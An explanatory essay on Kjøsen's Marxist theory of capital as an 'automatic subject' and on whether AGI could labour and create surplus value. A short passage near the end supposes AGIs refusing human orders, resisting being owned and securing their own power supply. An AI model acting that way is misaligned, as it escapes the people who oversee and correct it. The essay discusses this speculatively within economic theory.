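# Atle Mikkola Kjøsen on capital as an automatic subject and artificial intelligence

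## Marx's automatic subject and how Kjøsen came to it

Atle Mikkola Kjøsen is a media scholar at the University of Western Ontario who writes on Karl Marx's theory of capital. He argues that capital is the subject of a capitalist economy, and that people fill the roles of buyer, seller, worker and capitalist, in which other people, or possibly machines, could replace them. In other work, alone and with two co-authors, he has asked what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do the full range of intellectual work people do, took over those roles. His argument about capital as the subject rests on a few pages of Marx's *Capital*, whose first volume appeared in 1867.

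### How 100 becomes 110

For Marx, a commodity is a useful thing made for sale. Besides being useful, it has value, which is its social worth as a product of labour. Marx measures value by the labour time normally needed to make the thing, so a weaver who takes twice as long as others does not make cloth worth twice as much.

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx compares two ways commodities and money change hands. In the first, a peasant sells a quarter of corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C-M-C, commodity to money to commodity, or selling in order to buy. It ends when the peasant wears the clothes. To repeat it, he has to bring more corn to market, and his needs limit how often he will do so.

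A merchant, by contrast, pays £100 for 2,000 pounds of cotton and resells it for £110. This is M-C-M, buying in order to sell, and it begins and ends with money. Sums of money differ only in size, so the exchange would be pointless if the merchant meant to end up with the same £100. The full formula is therefore M-C-M′, where M′ = M + ΔM, or here 110 = 100 + 10. Marx calls the increment ΔM surplus value. Unlike the peasant, who spent his £3, the merchant has advanced his £100, and Marx uses "capital" to mean value that someone advances in order to get back more value.

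The merchant has the same reason to enlarge £110 as he had to enlarge £100, since both are limited sums of money. If he advances the £110 at the same rate of return, he gets £121, then £133.10, and so on. If he spends it on himself, it stops being capital, and if he locks it in a chest, it doesn't grow. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital "has therefore no limits". This claim is about the aim of the process, which no sum of money would complete, whereas the peasant's process is complete when he has his clothes. Many capitals still shrink or disappear, and Marx allows that the merchant may have to sell his cotton for £50.

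Marx still has to explain where the extra ten pounds comes from. Trade alone cannot produce it, because what one merchant gains by buying low or selling high, another trader loses, and the total stays the same. Marx's answer is labour-power, the capacity to work, which a wage-worker sells for a time. Its value is the value of the food, housing and other goods that keep the worker going, but its use is labour, which adds new value. Suppose a mill owner lays out £100, with £60 going on cotton and wear to the machines and £40 on wages, and the spinners add £50 of value during the time he has hired them for. The yarn is worth £110. The spinners have received the full value of what they sold, and the owner has gained £10.

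The middle term of M-C-M′ therefore includes production. Marx's *Capital Volume II* describes the circuit in three stages: the capitalist buys labour-power and means of production, uses them up in making a commodity worth more than they were, and sells it. In his work on androids, Kjøsen asks whether a machine could ever create new value as the workers do.

### The automatic subject

When the merchant's £100 goes through the circuit, the coins go to the cotton dealer, the cotton goes to a customer, and different coins come back. On Marx's account, only value lasts from beginning to end, first as money, then as cotton, then as a larger sum of money. At this point Marx writes, in the Penguin edition that Kjøsen uses (page 255), that value "becomes transformed into an automatic subject". In the 1887 English translation, value instead "assumes an automatically active character", which leaves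 out the noun "subject", on which Kjøsen's reading depends.

"Subject" here is Hegel's term for, roughly, something that stays itself through its changes of form and brings those changes about, not a mind. In a footnote in *Human Material in the Communication of Capital*, Kjøsen (2013) describes capital as a subject that lacks consciousness and compares it to Azathoth, the "Blind Idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, which lives at the centre of the universe unaware of its own existence. Micaloni (2024) argues, in a chapter on Marx's account of large-scale industry, that "automatic" refers to a capacity for self-motion and not to a mechanical response to an outside push.

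It is debatable how literally Marx meant this. His tone in the passage is mocking: he writes that value has acquired an "occult quality" that lets it add value to itself, and that it brings forth living offspring, or at least lays golden eggs. He ends the chapter by saying that M-C-M′ is the formula of capital as it appears at first sight in buying and selling, and two chapters later he turns to labour-power to explain the increase in value. On one reading, the automatic subject is only how capital looks to someone who sees exchange but not production. Another reading is that capital's movement really does constrain everyone who takes part in it, even though workers supply the growth.

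Kjøsen takes the stronger reading, writing that the subject in the capitalist mode of production is "value-as-capital". He pairs the passage with a line from the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of 1857–58, in which capital "exists as the subject of circulation". The chapter on M-C-M′ is not enough to settle which reading is right. Marx continues to describe capital's movement as endless in the rest of the book, which favours Kjøsen's reading, but he stops treating value as something that increases by itself.

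### Personification and fetishism

Value needs a person to take it to market. Marx calls a person who fills such an economic role a bearer, or the personification of an economic category. The owner of the £100 is a capitalist only in so far as his sole motive in business is to get more wealth, and to that extent he is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". The consciousness and will are his own, but their aim comes from the circuit. A mill owner who is also a father or an opera-goer has other aims in those roles. Marx likens the capitalist to a miser because both want wealth without limit, but the miser keeps his money out of circulation while the capitalist keeps putting it back in.

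In passages that Kjøsen quotes at length, Marx argues that competition, more than greed, holds the capitalist to his role. If one mill owner finds a cheaper way of spinning and undersells the rest, they must adopt the method or go under, whatever they think of its effects on their workers. Marx imagines a worker telling his employer that he may be a model citizen, perhaps even a member of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, but that the thing he represents has no heart in its breast. This is the least mysterious part of the doctrine, because it requires only a market that ruins owners who stop behaving like capitalists, with no hidden agent behind them.

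Fetishism is Marx's name for the way relations between people appear as powers belonging to things. He took the word from European writing on religion, in which a fetish was an object that worshippers credited with powers. The peasant and the tailor never discuss how much farming and tailoring their society needs. They deal with each other through corn, clothes and money. The £3 expresses how the peasant's labour counts relative to everyone else's, but it looks like a property of the corn, just as weight is. Understanding this does not free anyone from it, because a peasant who has read Marx still has to sell at the going price. Kjøsen makes the same point about a "class conscious, militant anarchist communist".

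Capital takes this appearance further. Money in a savings account seems to produce interest by itself, with no factory or worker in sight. Marx writes this shortened form as M-M′, money that is worth more money.

If value's power to increase itself is an appearance that Marx set out to explain, a theory that starts from capital as the acting subject may accept the appearance and leave out the explanation. Kjøsen concedes that his 2013 description, which sets aside class struggle and assumes for the sake of argument that production runs on autopilot, "veers close to a fetishism of capital". He presents it as a selective reading of Marx, meant to find out how much of capital's movement one can describe without giving human beings a special place in it.

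### "Inhuman power"

The 2019 book takes its title from the phrase "inhuman power" in Marx's *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, written more than twenty years before *Capital* was published. Marx describes a poor man's cellar, a dwelling he can never treat as home because the landlord will throw him out if he does not pay the rent. Marx generalises from this that what a person needs belongs to someone else, that a person's own activity has become something other than itself, and that in the end everything is under the sway of "inhuman power". He adds in brackets that this applies to the capitalist too.

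The bracketed remark anticipates the later idea that owners, like workers, serve the process. But Marx's theory was different in 1844. He had no account of surplus value and was writing about estrangement, the condition in which people's own powers confront them as something foreign. On this view, a power is inhuman in contrast to the human powers that people have lost and might recover. That fits uneasily with Kjøsen's experiment in a Marxism that does not privilege human beings, and Kjøsen himself says that human practice is at the centre of Marx's theory.

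Kjøsen had already used the phrase in the closing part of the 2013 article. In *Inhuman Power*, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) quote it in the translation "finally an inhuman power rules over everything". They grant that the young Marx was not writing about artificial intelligence or robots, but they call AI "the power of autonomous capital", a thesis the three put forward jointly.

### Kjøsen's texts in order

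Kjøsen came to the automatic subject from media theory. In the acknowledgements to his doctoral dissertation, *Capital's Media*, Kjøsen (2016) traces the connection to Bernd Frohmann's seminar at Western Ontario. The seminar gave him his first academic exposure to Marshall McLuhan, Paul Virilio and Friedrich Kittler, and he began to explore links between Marx and this kind of media theory there. Kittler, a German theorist who treated human beings as components of information systems alongside machines and institutions, became the most important of the three for the 2013 article. Kjøsen had chosen the university to work with Nick Dyer-Witheford, who wrote *Cyber-Marx*. Dyer-Witheford supervised the dissertation and encouraged lines of thought that, in Kjøsen's words, "more orthodox Marxists would likely have shut down".

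Kjøsen's reading of Marx also comes largely from Germany. His dissertation builds on the *Neue Marx-Lektüre*, or New Marx Reading, a school that concentrates on the forms value takes, such as commodity, money and capital, and on how those forms constrain the people who use them. Readers in this school treat the automatic subject as a central concept. The 2013 article quotes one of them, Hans-Georg Backhaus, who describes a society's total capital as a "real total subject", indifferent to the fortunes of individuals.

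The texts that bear on the argument are these:

- In 2012 Kjøsen and Vincent Manzerolle published "The Communication of Capital" in the journal *tripleC*, an article he later cited for the idea that Marx's account of circulation can serve as a theory of communication.
- On 18 January 2013, at Western Ontario, he gave the talk "Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?", based on a paper for a course of Dyer-Witheford's, which he has called the highlight of his graduate career.
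- Later in 2013 came *Human Material in the Communication of Capital*, which treats people as replaceable carriers of value and mentions the android talk in its last footnote.
- The 2016 dissertation asks what a medium is under capitalism and answers that nothing is one by nature: a container ship or a distribution centre becomes a medium when it functions within and for the circulation of capital.
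- In 2018 he published "Träumen Androiden vom Mehrwert?", whose title is the German for that of the talk, in the theatre, film and media journal *Maske und Kothurn*.
- In 2019 Pluto Press brought out *Inhuman Power*, which he wrote with Dyer-Witheford and James Steinhoff, then a doctoral candidate in the same faculty.
- In 2021 he and Steinhoff edited an issue of the Marxist journal New Proposals (2021) on whether Marxism could join with transhumanism, the movement that wants to enhance human beings through technology.

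The editors' introduction to New Proposals credits Kjøsen alone with applying Marx's theory of value to "a transhumanist vision of an android future", and separately credits Steinhoff with work on the philosophical links between the two traditions. The android argument is therefore Kjøsen's own, and it precedes the book by six years. A Spanish translation of the book, *Poder inhumano*, came out in Buenos Aires in 2024. Pluto's page for Dyer-Witheford and colleagues lists Kjøsen as an assistant professor in Western Ontario's Faculty of Information and Media Studies.

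## People as replaceable carriers of capital

In *Human Material in the Communication of Capital*, Kjøsen describes the movement of value roughly as an engineer would describe a telephone line, and then looks at what people contribute to it. For example, a bus driver might buy a kettle for £20 from a supermarket chain that spent £16 on metal, machinery and wages to make it.

### The circuit as a communication system

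The American mathematician Claude Shannon developed a general theory of communication in the 1940s. In his model, a source selects a message, a transmitter encodes it as a signal, a channel carries the signal and adds noise, and a receiver decodes it for a destination. Meaning is irrelevant to the model, so even gibberish counts as a message. This suits Kjøsen's argument because, on Marx's account, value can take the form of kettles or landmines equally well, as long as somebody buys them.

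Kjøsen considers two ways of matching capital to a model of communication, and prefers the one in which value itself is the signal. In the other, which he finds tempting but insufficient, workers and materials are the source, the factory encodes labour as surplus value, the market is the channel, and the sale decodes the signal into money, which returns to the start as new capital. In his preferred version, labour became "coded" as value when people lost the land and tools they had lived by and had to sell their labour-power, and it stays coded as long as they have no other way to live. Buying and selling do the encoding and decoding. In the example, the signal is the £16 that goes into the factory, grows to £20 there, sits on a shelf as a kettle and comes out as £20 in the till. It remains capital only if the chain invests it again.

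Kjøsen writes that capital itself selects the message, which in Marx's words is "Accumulate! Accumulate!" Since his capital is as unaware as Lovecraft's Azathoth and cannot decide anything, "selects" can only mean that people have set up the circuit so that only one message can be sent.

A year earlier, in *The Communication of Capital*, Manzerolle and Kjøsen (2012) had already called capital an "anti-human subject" and described workers and capitalists as relays. They were mainly interested in speed. Value is not in production while it sits on a shelf, so firms look for faster transport and faster ways to pay. In a footnote, they call Marx's treatment of capital as an agent a "rhetorical strategy". The 2013 article omits this qualification and calls capital an "independently acting agent".

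### People as components

The account of what people do in such a system comes from Friedrich Kittler, who used the term "discourse network" for the technologies and institutions with which a culture selects, stores and processes data. In his description of the German network of around 1800, mothers taught infants to speak by repeating simple sounds until they became words, as "ma" became "Mama". Children learned to expect meaning in every sound, and as adults they heard it in the wind in the trees. Kittler treats this sensitive, interpreting reader as a product of the network. By 1900 the typewriter and the gramophone had taken over some of what people had thought only a soul could do. For Kittler, it does not matter whether humans, gods or technical devices occupy the positions in a communication system, as long as something performs the functions.

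Kjøsen applies this to economic roles. The driver is a worker during her shift, having sold her labour-power to a bus company, and becomes a buyer when she enters a supermarket as an owner of money. The roles persist as different people fill them, and another customer could replace her without changing the circuit. Kjøsen calls economic forms, such as money and commodities, capital's "media" and the people who carry out their functions its "mediums".

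He then compares a role to a conditional instruction in a computer program: IF you inhabit an economic category, THEN execute its logic. An owner of money who needs a kettle buys one, and an owner of kettles sells to whoever pays the price. Kjøsen claims that the reasoning behind these acts lies in the things being exchanged, and that a person copies and runs it while in the role. As evidence, he cites Marx's observation that people who trade unknowingly treat different kinds of work as amounts of the same thing. The driver swaps £20 earned by driving for the product of someone else's metalwork without thinking about labour. Kjøsen likens her to a writer of English, who never puts a "b" after an initial "j" and has probably never noticed the rule.

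The comparison holds for people's unawareness. But people can act in regular ways without a program making them do so, and Kjøsen needs two further steps to explain what compels them.

### Narrowed choice and competition

He takes the first of them from Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who studied the early theory of computing in the 1950s. Lacan called the animal a "jammed machine" because its environment has fixed its settings. Human beings are freer only in the sense that they have more options. Shannon's theory measures this kind of freedom in bits of information. A choice among eight equally likely options carries three bits, a choice between two carries one, and a choice with a single option carries none.

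Kjøsen argues that an economic role limits a person's choices for as long as he or she occupies it. In another kind of society, the driver might take a kettle from a common store or make one in a shared workshop. Where nearly everything useful is for sale and she owns no workshop, she can only buy a kettle or go without. In acts of exchange, Kjøsen writes, there are "no human beings, only programmable human matter". He treats communication as the extent to which a sender limits the receiver's choices, and concludes that capital communicates very effectively.

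That goes further than the step allows. Kjøsen says that the jamming is temporary and concedes in a footnote that a sale is predictable only from the standpoint of capital as a whole. No single firm can count on selling its own kettles. He also quotes Anselm Jappe, a critic of value whose work he draws on, as saying that a person is never quite identical with the role and may feel it as a straitjacket. The model predicts that people who have wages but no workshops will buy things, but not which things they will buy or whether they will join a boycott or a union.

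Competition is the best-supported part of the argument, because it puts pressure on kind and greedy directors alike. Suppose the chain's director would like to keep the cashiers, but rival chains put in self-service tills and cut the price of a kettle to £19. The director can hold out for a while, but the chain will lose customers. Marx writes that the laws of competition enter the capitalist's consciousness as motives, so the director may come to sincerely want the new tills.

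Even so, the passage from Marx that Kjøsen quotes to establish this point contains an exception. Marx says that capital takes no account of the worker's health and life "unless society forces it to do so". A legal limit on the working day binds all competitors at once, so obeying it puts none of them at a disadvantage. What competition enforces therefore depends partly on politics, which the article sets aside.

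### Checkouts and trading algorithms

If a role requires only the ability to perform its function, a non-human could fill it. Kjøsen points out that Marx always pictures exchange as taking place between two human owners. But at a self-service till, the bus driver deals with a machine, and Kjøsen takes this as a sign that non-humans can stand in for humans.

His other example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell securities in millionths of a second. Manzerolle and Kjøsen describe a new Atlantic cable, about 310 miles shorter than the existing route, meant to cut transmission time between London and New York from 65 milliseconds to 59. By the estimates they cite, a single millisecond could be worth as much as $100 million a year to a trading house. No human trader can act within a millisecond, so in that interval the program replaces the trader. Kjøsen notes that this happens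 in the shortened circuit of finance, M-M′, which involves no production.

The till does a cashier's work (with some unpaid help from the customer), but the £20 belongs to the chain. Likewise, when a trading program loses money, the firm and its investors bear the loss. Marx's buyers and sellers have to recognise each other as owners of property, and neither the till nor the program owns anything. So the examples support only the claim that machines can carry out exchanges for owners who are people or companies. Kjøsen also calls it "conceivable" that people will drop out of the circuit altogether, and mentions Charles Stross's science fiction, in which capitalism outlives humanity or drives it from the solar system. He leaves open whether machines could also replace workers as creators of value.

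### What the autopilot assumption leaves out

All this rests on the assumption, which Kjøsen makes for the sake of argument, that production and class struggle run on autopilot. Near the end of the article, he seems to treat this assumption more like a conclusion. He writes that because commodity production aims at profit and not at human needs, it makes sense to assume that accumulation runs on autopilot. This doesn't follow, because production that aims only at profit can still break down when workers refuse to take part.

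A description that assumes away resistance cannot show that capital is autonomous. Resistance could enter Shannon's model as noise, but Kjøsen acknowledges in a footnote that his own version lacks noise. He wonders whether class struggle and digital piracy are noise that interrupts the circuit, or whether noise from living workers is what allows capital to expand. He does not choose between these very different theories. His choice of Shannon also matters because in the rival model of the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, an audience can refuse a message or read it against the sender's intention. Shannon's sender and receiver are on the same side, and Kjøsen carries this over to the bus driver and capital, who both need the sale to go through, though he calls this mutual interest "perverse" because it grew out of people's loss of any other way to live.

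The 2012 article is more careful on this point. Manzerolle and Kjøsen stress that for Marx nothing guarantees that a capital will complete its circuit, and the kettle may go unsold. They add, citing research on logistics, that streamlined supply chains have weakened labour in general but have given more bargaining power to workers at strategic points in the network. For example, the dockers who unload the kettles can halt the signal by stopping work.

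A deeper form of the objection is that people packed the kettle, set its price and wrote the software in the till. If capital's movement consists of human acts like these, it seems wrong to credit the movement to capital.

Kjøsen's sources in value-form theory, the German-influenced reading of Marx, have an answer. Michael Heinrich holds that Marx's theory of value uncovers a structure to which individuals must conform whatever they think. Helmut Reichelt writes that people's conscious acts generate, reproduce and carry out constraints of which they are unaware. On this view, each time the driver pays for a kettle she helps to maintain the rule that kettles cost money, though she cannot opt out of it. Jappe draws the political lesson that people need to free themselves from their roles rather than expect liberation through them.

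The reply works against the objection that the domination is an illusion because people create it. People can together cause a bank run that none of them can stop alone. But the reply doesn't support Kjøsen's last step. If people reproduce the constraints by acting under them, then a circuit without people would need something else to reproduce them, and in the passages Kjøsen quotes, neither Heinrich nor Reichelt says what that could be.

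### What the dissertation concedes

Kjøsen's 2016 dissertation keeps the autopilot assumption, quoting it from the article, and applies the same method to shipping containers, warehouses and payment systems. Kjøsen is as blunt as before about the people who work with them, writing that a woman who carries goods to market on her back is a vehicle and that truck drivers and crane operators are the "thinking organs" of their machines.

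Kjøsen is now more explicit about the drawbacks of this approach. He cites Werner Bonefeld, who objected that Moishe Postone, another theorist of value, had turned human action into an attribute of things. Bonefeld argued that human social relations are the substance of capital, however independent it appears. Kjøsen agrees, and concedes that a critic could correctly accuse his own presentation of veering towards fetishism. He defends it as a way of presenting circulation, modelled on the second volume of Marx's *Capital*, where human activity hardly appears. He also calls class struggle the "engine" of capitalism, without which there would be no exploitation and no surplus value to circulate.

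The dissertation gives an example of how the programming can change. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014, people in northern Liberia risked infection when they travelled to market for food. When the World Food Programme brought food to their villages, they no longer had that reason to travel. The instruction to go to market had come from the way food was made available, so it lapsed when that changed. Kjøsen concludes more generally that capital's movement is a product of human behaviour, and that people can change it.

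This replaces a bold claim about what people are with a claim about what one can see by temporarily leaving them out of the analysis. It also makes the speculation about a capitalism without people harder to defend, because machines would have to replace what drives capital as well as the people who carry it. Steinhoff and Kjøsen (2021) later make a similar point in *Marxist Transhumanism or Transhumanist Marxism?*, where they criticise left accelerationists, who want to speed up technology to get beyond capitalism, for dropping the antagonism between capital and labour.

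### The dispute since 2024

Beverley Best's *The Automatic Fetish* (2024) gives the value-form side a fuller account of impersonal rule. A review at MR Online presents the book as an answer to critics who say that value-form theorists read only the opening chapters of *Capital*. Best works through the third volume, where many capitals compete. Suppose two industries each invest £100, and workers in the first produce £30 of surplus value while workers in the second, which uses more machinery, produce £10. Investors move their money towards the higher return until both industries earn about £20. Nobody planned this result, and each investor sees the profit as a reward for the money invested, which hides labour's part in producing it.

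Best told O'Brien in *The Perceptual Physics of Capital* that fetishism is an objective process, not a mistake in people's heads. She compares value to a "social thermostat" that regulates production, and mentions consciousness and will only as things value would need in order to care. She agrees with Kjøsen up to this point, but she traces all wealth under capitalism to people's cooperative labour and says that only a collective subject, people struggling together, could replace the system. In the Cleveland Review of Books' *Inhuman Intelligence*, Jordan Ecker reads her book as showing that a "misaligned artificial intelligence" already animates the world. That phrase is Ecker's, and it is a stronger claim than Best's comparison to a thermostat.

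The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli approaches the problem through labour. His lecture *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025), given in London that November, describes a split in Western critical theory between explanations of automation that start from the organisation of work and those that start from value. Value theories, as he presents them, usually treat capital as choosing among technologies from outside, according to profitability, and rarely explain why a machine is designed as it is. Labour theories hold that managers first divide work into simple tasks and engineers then build machines to perform them. He adds theories that stress the measurement of work and theories that stress resistance, such as the Italian Marxist Mario Tronti's 1964 claim that workers' struggles come first and capitalist development responds to them.

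If Tronti is right, Kjøsen has set aside a cause of the movement he describes. The high-frequency cable fits Tronti's argument poorly, since trading firms paid for it to beat one another and no strike was involved. Pasquinelli himself says that automation tends to arrive where labour is costly and resistance is strong, but that other factors matter too. He wants an "organic theory" to join the different explanations, and says that nobody has one yet.

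The self-service till shows why Kjøsen's argument needs an account of labour as well as competition. Competition explains why a supermarket would want to replace its cashiers, but not why it could. Cashiers once had to know or look up prices and key them in. Barcodes made that unnecessary, and most of what remained was passing goods across a scanner, which a customer can do. Managers and engineers had reorganised the work to fit the self-service till before it replaced cashiers.

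## Whether artificial workers could keep capitalism going

A supermarket that replaces its cashiers with self-service tills saves their wages. But Marx holds that only human labour creates new value, so his theory implies that profit would disappear if every firm replaced all its workers. An economy run entirely by machines could produce plenty of goods but no surplus value. Kjøsen has to resolve this difficulty to argue that capital might continue without people.

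### How automation lowers the profit rate

Marx divides the money a capitalist advances into two parts. Constant capital (c) pays for materials, buildings and machines. It is constant because it only passes its own value on to the product. For example, an oven that costs £1,000 and lasts for 10,000 meals adds 10p to the value of each. Variable capital (v) pays wages, and it is variable because workers add more value than they are paid. The profit rate is this surplus value (s) divided by all the capital advanced, or s/(c + v).

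Suppose the firms in an economy invest a total of £100 million, and workers produce £1 of surplus value for every £1 of wages. If the firms spend £80 million on constant capital and £20 million on wages, surplus value is £20 million and the profit rate is 20%. If they automate until they spend £95 million on constant capital and £5 million on wages, the rate falls to 5%. If they spend all £100 million on constant capital, workers produce no surplus value and the rate is zero.

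No single firm has a reason to stop automating, since the first to automate earns extra profit until its rivals catch up. The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel called full automation "the absolute inner limit of the capitalist mode of production" and expected capital to resist it beyond a certain point. Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that competition would push firms past that point.

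Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, turns the argument into a model. AGI takes over a share α of all labour tasks L, at a cost of m per task. The wage per task is w, each pound of wages yields e pounds of surplus value, and firms already have c₀ of other constant capital. The profit rate is then

r = ew(1 − α)L / [c₀ + mαL + w(1 − α)L].

The example above fits this formula if L is 20, c₀ is 80, and e, w and m are all 1. Cheaper machines barely raise the profit rate. When machines do three quarters of the tasks and cost nothing, firms earn £5 million on £85 million, or just under 6%. Song proves that the rate falls as α rises for any positive values of the other quantities, even when AGI costs less than the wage. The rate approaches zero but never reaches it, because AGI in the model comes close to being able to do every task but never quite can.

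The proof assumes that AGI passes on value and creates none. It therefore shows what follows from Marx's premise, but it cannot be evidence against the view that an AGI might be an exception to that premise.

### AI as "means of cognition"

Present-day AI is no such exception, according to the first chapter of *Inhuman Power*. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues treat it as fixed capital, the part of constant capital that lasts through many rounds of production, like the oven. They expect it to become infrastructure, as railways did in the nineteenth century. They call this infrastructure the "means of cognition", equipment for perceiving and reasoning that firms could use as they use electricity. A chatbot that answers a shop's customers would be a small part of it.

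The three see the aim of this development as giving capital "unprecedented independence from labour". In 2019 it still depended on a great deal of labour, and *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a long summary of the book, mentions low-paid workers in Indonesia, India and Venezuela who cleaned the data. But even if firms needed fewer of them every year, the difficulty would remain, because AI is fixed capital. It can speed up deliveries or let fewer people do the same work, but it adds no more value than it cost.

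The book also considers a "perfect machine" that copies itself out of raw materials and never wears out. Its products would be so cheap that workers could live on much lower wages, leaving more of the value they add as surplus. But lower wages can raise the profit rate only up to a point. In the example, the workers who earn £5 million add £10 million of value. If their wages fell almost to nothing, surplus value would approach £10 million and the profit rate about 10.5%. Without any workers, there would be no wages to cut, and the rate would be zero again.

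Kjøsen's 2013 android talk started from the same point. *The Night Shift* (Socialist Studies, 2024) cites it for the view that even sophisticated robots are "dead labour", the stored result of past work, and that a world of self-replicating robots would not be capitalist. In the third chapter of *Inhuman Power*, the three co-authors together look for the conditions under which a machine would stop being dead labour.

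### Whether a machine could labour

Marx kept the word "labour" for human beings. He wrote that a bee's honeycomb would put many architects to shame, but that even the worst architect builds the structure in his mind first. He counted animals' work, like that of machines, as something people use. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues reject this restriction, partly because research has found animals more intelligent than Marx allowed. They keep his description of labour as involving imagination, learning and the ability to adapt, and ask whether an AGI could fit it.

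Excelling at one task would not make a machine a worker. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go with moves that people would have called creative if a person had made them. The book does not count this as labour, because AlphaGo could only play Go. A machine would need the breadth of a human worker, who can drive a taxi this year and cook the next, and the ability to imagine a result and work towards it. The book leaves open whether the machine would also have to be conscious, since it might be possible to be intelligent without being conscious.

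By late 2026 AI could do much more than AlphaGo. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that on 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard optimisation problems. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines lack imagination. Mathematicians had already set the problem, but an architect also works to a client's brief. The proof is weaker evidence that AI can do a wide range of work, because inventing a construction in theoretical computer science is very different from nursing a patient or repairing a roof.

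Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, also makes the question depend on ability, but argues that only humans have the ability needed to create value. He imagines replacing a taxi driver in a closed box with a robot that costs the same and drives in exactly the same way. Customers notice nothing and the company's profit stays the same, so the robot at first seems to create as much value as the driver did. But when people later start wanting restaurant meals at home, human drivers notice and begin delivering food between fares, while the robots go on carrying passengers. Wright concludes that people have "universal causal powers", that machines have only particular ones, and that surplus value comes from the human capacity to work harder or find better ways of working.

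This defence soon became outdated, because current AI models can easily suggest that idle taxis could carry meals. Wright expected the gap to narrow, and allowed that future machines might be "hybrid capital", able to produce surplus value for a while before becoming obsolete. So his position differs from the book's mainly on timing. Ross asked in 2023 whether Wright would call ChatGPT a source of value.

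Ross thinks ability does not determine whether a worker creates surplus value. Einstein worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office. His theory transformed industry, but on Marx's account only the patent work contributed to profit, because an employer had paid for it. Ross thinks Wright confuses an increase in what an economy can produce with an increase in profit. If Ross is right, an AGI could be as inventive as Einstein and still create no surplus value.

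### Doubly free machines

*Inhuman Power* agrees with Ross up to this point. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, the book rejects the inference that because labour creates value and AGIs labour, AGIs create value. It does so because AGIs do not sell their labour-power. When a taxi company buys a robot, it pays for the whole machine, which already has a value when it enters production, as the car does. The robot cannot sell the company its capacity to work, because the company already owns that capacity.

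Marx describes the wage-worker as free in a double sense. She owns her labour-power and can sell it for a limited time, which a slave cannot do. She is also "free" of land, tools and anything else she could live by, so she has to sell her labour-power, unlike a peasant with enough land. The book applies both conditions to AGIs. An AGI would have to be a legal person able to make a contract. It would also have to need electricity, computing power and bandwidth, and be able to get them only by buying them. It would then have to compete with people and other AGIs for a job.

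In the earlier example of an economy with £95 million of constant capital, the remaining £5 million could pay the wages of AGIs instead of people. The AGIs would spend their wages on electricity and other upkeep. If they added £20 million of new value, surplus value would be £15 million and the profit rate would be 15%, with no human workers.

However, the £20 million assumes that AGIs do twice as much labour as the human workers, who added £10 million for the same wages. Marx measures value by the time normally needed to make something, so this assumption is less modest than it may seem for workers that never sleep. If AGIs write reports in a second and every firm uses them, a second becomes the normal time and the reports lose most of their value. AGIs would therefore have to work many hours, not just produce a great deal. It is unclear how to count those hours when a thousand copies of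 one program run side by side.

Ross's argument about ownership helps to show why the book's argument depends on double freedom. If a robot makes goods worth more than the robot costs, other investors in a competitive market will buy the same robot and make the same goods until the price falls and the gain disappears. Ross then imagines a robot that reproduces itself, working four hours a day for its own upkeep and six hours making a widget for its owner. Since the widget costs the owner nothing, competition would drive its price to zero, leaving the owner with useful widgets but no profit. Ross compares this robot to a slave, who on his reading of Marx produces no surplus value either.

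Ross concludes that machines can never be a source of profit, however advanced they become, because they are commodities. But a doubly free AGI would sell its labour-power without selling itself, as a human worker does. It would not be a commodity, so Ross's reason for excluding machines would not apply to it. Ross can therefore be right that owned robots create no surplus value even if the book is right that waged ones would.

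### Why hire an AGI?

But AGIs would begin as property, and it is hard to see why any firm would give up owning them. A taxi company that owns an AGI pays for its electricity and keeps all the fares. If the company hires one instead, it has to pay a wage that covers the same electricity, and the AGI can ask for more or leave. An owner also has to pay for the AGI itself, but software can be copied cheaply.

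On Marx's theory, firms as a whole would lose by owning their AGIs, because the general profit rate would go to zero instead of 15%. But no company would see this in its own accounts. Kjøsen's earlier argument about competition also implies that a company that chose to pay wages to free AGIs would lose business to rivals that owned theirs. Competition, which is supposed to make capitalists serve capital, would therefore make them undermine it.

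Governments could remove the choice by making it illegal to own an AGI, a rule that would bind every firm, as a limit on working hours does. AGIs might also resist being owned. Wright thinks that machines equal to people would probably not take orders from them, and an owner might then find it cheaper to offer wages. But double freedom also requires that workers have no other way to live, and an AGI strong enough to win its freedom might also be strong enough to secure its own power supply. It would then not have to work for anyone. Somebody would have to both recognise AGIs as persons and leave them with nothing to live on, whereas human workers were already people when they lost their land.

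Nothing like this had happened by late 2026. Businesses pay for AI by the amount they use, which looks a little like a wage, but the money goes to the company that owns the model, just as someone who hires a horse pays the stable. The systems that prove theorems own neither their code nor the computers they run on. Although AI has come much closer to being able to labour, it is no closer to selling its labour-power, and more capable models alone would not change that.

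### Human work and the market for goods

Capitalism might instead survive automation because it keeps creating new work for people. George Caffentzis, a Marxist who has defended the claim that machines create no value, argued that when machinery replaces labour in one part of the economy, labour-intensive work grows in another, as service jobs have since the 1980s. According to the publisher's summary of his 2013 essay collection, *In Letters of Blood and Fire*, even the most sophisticated machines cannot free capitalism from class struggle. This view directly challenges the idea in *Inhuman Power* of capital becoming independent of labour.

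In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, the economist Branko Milanovic explains how a fully automated industry could still be profitable. Investors even out profit rates across industries, as in Best's example, so the automated industry receives a share of the surplus value that workers produce elsewhere. Milanovic expects demand to grow for nursing, coaching, good teaching and other things that people prefer to get from other people, and he doubts that an artificial ice-skater would be as popular as a human one. He thinks the general profit rate might even rise.

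Offsetting automation would take a large number of workers in jobs such as nursing. Suppose two industries each advance £100 million, with £80 million in constant capital and £20 million in wages, and make a 20% profit. One of them then automates completely. For both to keep earning 20%, the other would have to raise its wage bill to £40 million, enough to hire everyone who lost their job and pay them the old wage. For the rate of profit to rise, it would have to employ more people than the two industries did before.

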